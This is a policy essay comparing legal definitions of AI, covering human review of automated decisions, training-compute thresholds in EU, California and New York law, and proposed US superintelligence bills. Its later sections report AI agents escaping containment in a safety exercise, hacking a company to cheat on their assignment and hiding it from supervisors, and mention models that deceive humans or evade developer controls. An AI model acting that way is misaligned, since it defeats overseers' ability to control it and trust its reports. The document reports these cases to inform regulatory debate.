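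In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people correct a biased tool. They asked 528 participants to choose among job candidates, with simulated AI recommendations that sometimes favoured one race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations were biased, participants chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. Employers might take more care than the participants because they are choosing real colleagues, but recruiters also work under more time pressure.

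Other evidence is more favourable to human review. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family and regularly used their own judgment, roughly as California's definition requires.

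People may also defer to software no more than they defer to one another. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Participants may still have followed either kind of advice without examining it carefully. The finding suggests that the problem lies in how people treat recommendations generally, so telling reviewers that computers make mistakes may not solve it.

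The studies suggest that what reviewers know and have time to consider matters more than their presence. The hotline staff had independent information, while the participants in the résumé experiments had little beyond the résumé and the recommendation. California's three conditions cover knowledge, procedure and authority, so they are considerably better than only requiring a human in the process. But none of them requires that reviewers have enough time. A reviewer who must decide 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may never find a reason to reject a score, even with the knowledge to read it and full authority to reject it.

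Workplace rules can also discourage staff from disagreeing with a tool. California's parole agents can override their tool's recommended response to a violation, but they have to identify specific factors that justify the change, and the department monitors their overrides. These controls are a sensible guard against favouritism, but they make disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing with it, so the tool may influence decisions more than the agents' formal authority suggests.

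### The case for narrow wording

One argument for narrow wording is that many ordinary tools "assist" somebody. A manager may consult a spreadsheet of sales figures before a promotion, and a landlord may use a calculator to compare a tenant's rent with their income. If the law required notices and explanations for each of these, people would receive so many that they would stop reading them. California's inventory law addresses this by exempting a list of tools. The privacy agency has a similar list, but exempts those tools only if they do not replace human decisions. A business therefore cannot avoid the rules by building an automatic rejection system in a spreadsheet.

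The privacy agency said it made the change to concentrate on a higher-risk use of the technology, make the rules simpler to apply and bring them closer to those of other jurisdictions. It also reserved the right to broaden the definition later. Starting with the clearest cases makes some sense, because a regulator supervising 30,500 businesses will learn less about each than one supervising 5,233. According to the National Law Review (2025), the agency projected that the revised package as a whole would save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, 64% of the earlier estimate.

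Its comparison with other jurisdictions is only partly right. The EU's data protection law also restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read those words broadly, holding that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. Under that reading, the law still covers the score when a loan officer makes the final decision but nearly always follows it. California's regulators or courts could reach a similar result by finding that such an officer does not really "review and analyze" anything, but California's text leaves more room for argument.

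Narrow wording makes enforcement easier only to a limited extent. It leaves fewer businesses to supervise, but coverage then depends on how a reviewer uses a tool's output, which outsiders cannot see. New York City's experience suggests that employers can then stay silent at little risk. California's inventory shows that broad wording does not guarantee disclosure either, although agencies reported six systems in use after the technology department questioned them more closely. The department asked, among other things, whether staff used a tool's output to make an immediate decision or as part of a fuller review. Under the "assist or replace" wording, a tool can count in either case, and the inventory includes the unemployment fraud software even though its output is only one of many factors. Under a "replace" test, a tool used as part of a fuller review could fall outside the law, so agencies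 would have had more reason to describe their reviews as thorough.

Records could make the narrower test easier to enforce. A business that claims human involvement could log how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they override the tool's recommendation. An override rate near zero could mean that the review is nominal or that the tool is good. To test the reviewers, the business could insert a few deliberately wrong scores and count how many they catch, much as airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

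## Defining frontier models by training compute

Whether a law on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, covers a given model mostly depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Developers can work out this number in advance, whereas coverage under New York City's hiring law depends on how much weight a recruiter gives a score, which outsiders cannot see. The EU sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York State set theirs at 10^26.

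### Why legislators chose compute

Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute are generally more capable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says compute is also relatively easy to define, measure and verify. Training the models that use the most compute costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers.

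Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before the model exists and can be tested. They have to reserve chips before training starts, so they know roughly how many operations it will use. The EU relies on this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, which can be before training begins.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities. The Commission still prefers it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that companies can estimate fairly easily.

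### The arithmetic

For many large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. The factor of 6 is there because the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula assumes that every parameter is active for every token. For some newer models, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, only the active parameters count.

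Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 3.6 × 10^25.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | EU line (10^25) | US state line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
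| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The first two rows are close to real models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took just under the EU's threshold.

Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the number of parameters, so a small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22.

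A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at half that speed would pass 10^25 operations in about 23 days and 10^26 in about 234 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the two runs would cost about $11 million and $112 million.

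### Two earlier American attempts

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" and set 10^26 as a provisional threshold for reporting to the government, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the order's term with the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and researchers' "frontier models". All three terms are meant to identify the most advanced systems, though they are not synonyms.

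California's legislature used the same threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Critics objected that computing gets cheaper, so the threshold would eventually cover ordinary models. In response, legislators added a requirement that a covered model's compute cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

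In September 2024, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, along with the much smaller o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. They add that no research had found models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the bill had mostly accepted this and defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4.

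### The current rules

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train them. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, releases it and then uses 2 × 10^25 more for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold.

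Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and report their assessments of that risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the act originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. An amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely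 with California*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that, as in California, the compute count includes later training and fine-tuning.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model is probably also outside California's law, because California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of training compute.

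The EU has two training-compute thresholds. Above the first, 10^23 operations, the Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Without the condition about output, the definition would cover many specialised models. For example, it excludes a weather model trained with 10^24 operations, and a model trained with the same amount of compute that can only transcribe speech.

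The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption but must prove its case, and the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

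The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This threshold is high, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the compute for initial training. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, while a 1% fine-tune takes 3 × 10^23. A company could use that smaller amount to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and, under this criterion, would have none of a provider's duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

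| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Compute line | 10^25, as a presumption | 10^26, fixed | 10^26, fixed |
| Company test | None | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Same as California |
| Later training by the developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
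| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |
| Model used only internally | Sometimes | Yes, mainly for large developers | Probably similar to California |

### Models that stay inside the company

The last row matters because a developer may use its strongest model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The duties in the EU's AI Act depend on a company placing a model on the market. The Commission interprets this phrase to include internal use for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a company's public chatbot might qualify, but one that only runs research experiments probably would not. The Act expressly excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

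If the developer intends to release the model, its duties start well before release. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main training run and expects the developer to assess systemic risk continuously from then on. But a company that never plans a release can easily stay outside the rules.

California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

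New York's definition of catastrophic risk likewise includes a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, as quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. That wording covers even a model that nobody outside the company has used.

The revenue test leaves a gap for developers that have funding but no sales. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, sells nothing and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for its own research. It is a frontier developer in California, so it must report critical safety incidents. But because it has no revenue, it does not need a framework or internal-use summaries, and it does not have to publish a report until it gives the model to somebody else. New York's original spending test could have covered this laboratory. Legislators use revenue to spare small companies, but revenue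 is a poor indicator of how powerful a company's unreleased models are.

### How many models cross each line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

The number of models above compute thresholds should rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2027 projection was 10 in a less aggressive scenario and 80 in a more aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Both are extrapolations, and Epoch's covers only public, notable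 models, so the number regulators will have to supervise could differ from either forecast.

The rise occurs because the thresholds are fixed while training runs grow. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the US one. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run becomes ten times bigger about every 17 months, so a threshold set at the frontier soon covers models well behind it.

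Outsiders have trouble telling whether a model is above a compute threshold. When developers publish too little, Epoch often estimates training compute from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but with an error of that size the true figure could be above 10^26. The developer knows the true figure, so compute is much easier for developers to measure than for outsiders to check. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* from the Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house science service, discusses the further problem of undeclared training runs.

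### Capability that the count misses

A training compute threshold becomes over-inclusive as the number of models above it rises. It can be under-inclusive at the same time if developers find ways to make models more capable without much more training compute.

One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company uses 10 trillion tokens to distil a 30-billion-parameter model from a frontier model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. By the formula, training the smaller model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold. The Commission does not require developers to add the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total, but they must count the compute used to generate private training data, including samples they discard. If the larger model had 1 trillion active parameters and generated 1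 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, that would add about 2 × 10^24 operations (two per parameter per token), for a total of about 3.8 × 10^24, still well below the threshold.

New York's original RAISE Act addressed this gap by also covering distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to a JD Supra article. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, so this provision could have covered models at about one-twentieth of the general threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version leaves distilled models out, so a distilled model is now covered only if it passes 10^26 operations by itself.

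Reinforcement learning raises a different problem because, although all three laws count its compute, for a time it gave developers more capability per operation than the older method of training on ever more text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on this later stage of training. Caputo (2025) argues that rules built on the older method will weaken as developers move away from it.

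That weakness may be partly temporary. Transformer adds that spending on the later stage was becoming comparable with the cost of initial training, and Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. If developers spend heavily on both stages, the total compute counted by the laws will again rise along with capability.

Extra computation at run time is harder to fit into these laws. A reasoning model usually gives better answers if it has longer to work on a question, and a company can also run many copies and keep the best answer, but neither changes the model's training compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime attaches duties to training compute and none to computation at run time. The paper suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model can sample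 answers repeatedly and reason at length. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative, and the real figure will vary greatly between tasks. Trying many answers helps most when a program can check them, as in coding, and much less when nobody can tell which is right.

Legislators could not simply add run-time computation to the training total. Training happens before release and uses a definite amount of computation, whereas run-time computation depends on what each user asks and pays for. A model might use a thousand times more on a hard proof than on a recipe. A popular chatbot would also accumulate a huge total by answering millions of easy questions, without becoming more dangerous.

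These techniques can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan question whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. OpenAI's o3-mini, which Epoch thinks was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding within months. Under the EU's rules, o1 would probably have been presumed to pose systemic risk, while o3-mini would not.

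### Have developers avoided the lines?

There seems to be no public case of a developer keeping a model below a threshold to avoid a law, or formally contesting a model's classification in the EU. A developer could be contesting a classification without the public knowing, since it makes its arguments to the Commission and can ask the Commission to protect business secrets.

Some models fall just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, including Llama 3 70B, the Chinese model Yi Lightning and Meta's video generator Movie Gen. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with almost four times that much compute, so it was evidently not trying to keep the Llama family below the threshold. Epoch also estimates that several models are just above it, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, both at 1.1 × 10^25. If developers had been avoiding the threshold, more of these models should have fallen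 below it. This is weak evidence that they weren't avoiding it, because the estimates are rough and developers trained most of these models before any duties applied.

OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, and Transformer and Epoch give commercial reasons for this. They say OpenAI was short of chips, which it also needed to serve customers and run experiments, and that reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve its product. The drop might look like an attempt to avoid regulation, but a company can train a more capable model with less compute without considering the law at all.

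In 2025, some in the industry asked the Commission to exclude compute used to generate synthetic data from training compute, arguing that little of this data reaches the final training run. The Commission kept that compute in the count unless the data is publicly accessible.

Other forms of gaming are hypothetical so far:

- A developer could use the margin of error. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a company could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that really took 1.04 × 10^25.
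- It could publish its synthetic data, which would remove the compute used to generate them from the EU total but also give the data to competitors.
- It could divide its research spending or revenue among several companies. California already adds affiliates' revenue together, which blocks the simplest version.

Frontier developers would gain little from such methods, because most are far above 10^25 and would have to cut a large part of their training to get below it. A mid-sized developer planning a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 would have a stronger incentive, because it could avoid the EU's presumption by training on a fifth less data, with only a small loss in performance. The Commission could still designate the model, but only if it became aware of it.

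Ball and Ramakrishnan predict that regulators who suspect gaming will audit developers' training practices, at considerable cost and with no matching gain in safety. They list several questions that these audits would have to settle, including whether failed training runs and synthetic data count. Eleven days after their paper appeared, the Commission answered some of these questions. For example, a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic samples that it rejected for better ones, but not the compute used in failed experiments that only taught its staff something. SB 53 does not go into this detail, so the same model could have different compute totals in California and the EU.

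### A first filter with a movable line

Defenders of thresholds reply that compute only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. The EU's law fits this description fairly well, because a developer can argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt, and the Commission can include a model below it. The American state laws fit it less well. Both cover a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations even if it performs badly, and exclude one trained with 9 × 10^25 however capable it is. In California, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

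Policymakers can also update a compute threshold as technology changes. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold and add other indicators on its own, through a delegated act. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result.

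Regulators who have the power to update a threshold may not use it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to revise a threshold based on 2023 technology, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Delay gives companies some benefit, because they can plan years of investment around a stable number.

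Changing the compute threshold would also solve only part of the problem. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, it would stop supervising dozens of models that are no longer near the frontier, but small reasoning models and distilled models would be even further below the threshold. Lowering it enough to cover those models would also cover many harmless ones. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, wants Congress to have a federal body develop a definition based on capabilities instead.

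### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep a numerical trigger but apply it to the developer. Their sample wording would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

Once the law covers a company, it also covers that company's small, distilled and internal models, so nobody has to calculate whether each one crosses a threshold. Regulators also don't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, instead of filing a report for each new model.

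Such a law could also address risks that do not come from any single model. In one example, a company has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Neither is especially worrying alone, but the agent might use the weaker model's knowledge. Other examples are a company that lets a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm and one that fails to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

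They expect some companies to try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but think courts could deal with this as they do in banking and labour law. With so few firms at the frontier, attempts would also be easy to notice.

Under-inclusion is a more serious objection, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to it. If dangerous capabilities spread, a company that spends $50 million on distilling a strong model could create a serious risk while staying far below the $1 billion threshold. A compute threshold would often miss that company too. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules even then, because new kinds of risk, such as sophisticated deception by AI agents, are likely to appear at those developers first.

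SB 53 already partly regulates how companies operate, since it requires large developers to have internal governance practices and to secure their unreleased models. But the trigger is still a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties concern only the company's frontier models. If a large developer built a dangerous agent from many small models, each below that threshold, its framework would not have to cover the agent. A trigger based on research spending would bring the agent under the law. It would also cover the hypothetical laboratory with $5 billion and no sales, provided it spent more than $1 billion of that money in a year.

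## Defining AI by what it can do: the US superintelligence proposals

A law that defines AI by what a system can do can cover an agent built from many small models, regardless of the compute behind each model or the developer's spending. The broadest American proposal of this kind is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

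### Three triggers in one bill

The Sanders bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines this as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Small differences in the wording of the first definition can change which systems it covers. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published before they introduced the bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A current model that translates, writes code and drafts contracts about as well as a competent professional arguably meets that test already. It is less clear that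 the same model outperforms people at most tasks. The answer also depends on which people the regulator compares it with, since a model may answer tax questions better than the average adult but worse than a tax lawyer.

The second trigger is a list of warning signs. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill calls such a sign a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The term covers any trait that might bring about superintelligence, and the bill names six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy, even internally, a system that displayed even one of them.

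The third trigger is training compute. Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Companies that build or sell such systems would then need a charter from the department.

### Testing the traits on current systems

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the list of traits would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop today. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more traits: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

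A system has the research trait if it can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's systems have the trait if "automate" means doing some of the work, but not if it means doing all of it.

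"Greatly accelerate" is just as open to interpretation. If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), which is a useful but modest gain. However, Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in research. A prosecutor could argue that this doubling counts as a great acceleration.

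The evidence on hacking and deception is more direct. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. A public product might refuse to act this way, but the bill would also cover systems a company only possesses or uses internally.

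Whether a model has the weapons trait depends on how much help counts as uplift and what that help is compared with. A chatbot that explains a chemistry textbook gives a beginner some help, but a library would too. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released some models with stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. On a cautious reading, those models might have the trait.

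Whether an AI system counts as self-modifying depends on what "functions" means. A coding agent can rewrite its own tools and stored instructions, which changes what it does next. It usually can't change its trained parameters while it runs, although an agent with access to enough chips could start training a copy of itself.

| Trait | Do current systems have it? |
|---|---|
| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Yes, if automating part of the work is enough |
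| Hack into computers | Yes |
| Deceive humans | Yes |
| Help design weapons of mass destruction | Possibly, depending on how much help counts |
| Modify its own functions | Yes for tools and instructions, usually not for parameters |

Since one trait is enough, Reason is right about the strongest current models. Its headline is too broad if "today's AI" means all AI, because a spam filter or a bank's model for predicting loan defaults has none of these traits. But some harmless programs could have one. For example, a poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and a program that designs better chips might greatly accelerate AI research. Reason describes the ban as covering any system with a listed trait, so a poker program would not be exempt just because it took little compute to train.

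The penalties make this breadth more serious. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and Reason notes that the criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The ban is also hard to reconcile with the charter system. If nearly every model above 10^25 operations has a precursor trait, the new department could lawfully approve few models.

### The sponsors' case

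A ban on superintelligence alone would apply only after somebody had built it, and the sponsors fear that people could not control it by then. Defining precursors would let the government act earlier. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", letting them make their products more advanced is irresponsible. On this view, the bill is meant to cover today's strongest models. Governments also restrict explosives because of the harm they could cause, which weakens Reason's complaint that the bill bans systems for what they could do.

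Casar rejected voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". He also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group. Their support suggests that some people in the industry share the concern, but it does not settle whether the six traits are the right criteria.

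The sponsors respond to the objection that foreign developers would carry on by saying that the United States should seek a worldwide ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes international agreements in the plan. Some people in the industry still oppose a mandatory domestic pause before an agreement exists. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

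By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so a narrower bill would first have to define it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes handing tasks to AI, even all the tasks that people can specify, from a closed loop in which AI builds its own successor. In the first case, he argues, people would still decide what to work on and connect the pieces. In Anthropic's figures, the highest level of automation was still at 0%. Narayanan considers the closed loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or "superintelligence".

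His test would not cover a company that uses AI to write code under real supervision, while the September bill might. But like California's privacy rules on automated decisions, his test depends on how much people still do, and companies could evade it in the same way. A laboratory could keep one employee to approve every experiment that the AI proposed.

### Three bills that start with testing

Three other federal proposals would use capability differently, by having the government or outside organisations test advanced models and using the results to help decide what developers may do with them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

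| Proposal | What it regulates | Who tests | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, systems with a precursor trait, and systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | New department reviews plans and models | Ban, pause and charters |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier AI | Independent organisations | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
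| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier models, including those used internally | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, power to block, limits on growth in capability |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. Under California and New York law, revenue affects only the heavier duties, which start above $500 million. The draft would therefore have fully covered more mid-sized companies but left out well-funded laboratories with no sales. FPF also found that, unlike the state laws, the draft did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's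 controls as a critical safety incident.

A version of FRONTIER introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Developers might have to check the same model against federal, California and New York definitions, but a gap in the federal definition would matter less because stronger state laws would still apply.

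The SAFE draft comes closest to the Sanders bill in addressing automated research. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require a set level of human oversight and "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Under the Sanders bill, a laboratory might break the law merely by possessing a model that speeds up research. Under the SAFE draft, possession alone would not be illegal, but the laboratory would have to stay within any limits CAISI set.

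This also affects how easily the rules can change. CAISI could tighten or relax a limit as it learned more, while the list of traits in the Sanders bill would be part of the statute. MONITOR's regulator would decide on models before each release, so it could examine the next one more strictly. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, takes the opposite approach. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. That gives companies more certainty and protects them from an agency that keeps expanding its own authority, but the definition may quickly go out of date.

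Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so its flexibility would come late. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would use about eleven times as much compute after those 18 months (5^1.5).

### One word for two things

While Congress was considering a ban on superintelligence, the White House started using the word for all AI. According to Roll Call, President Trump explained the change by saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". Executive Order 14434 changed the term but kept the statutory definition, so a program that forecasts a department's paper use can now be "Super Intelligence".

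In its older sense, superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people, and many researchers consider it hypothetical. Legislators use the word that way too. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the 2025 Senate bill requires close attention to projects moving towards "artificial superintelligence", including systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains and might modify themselves to escape human control.

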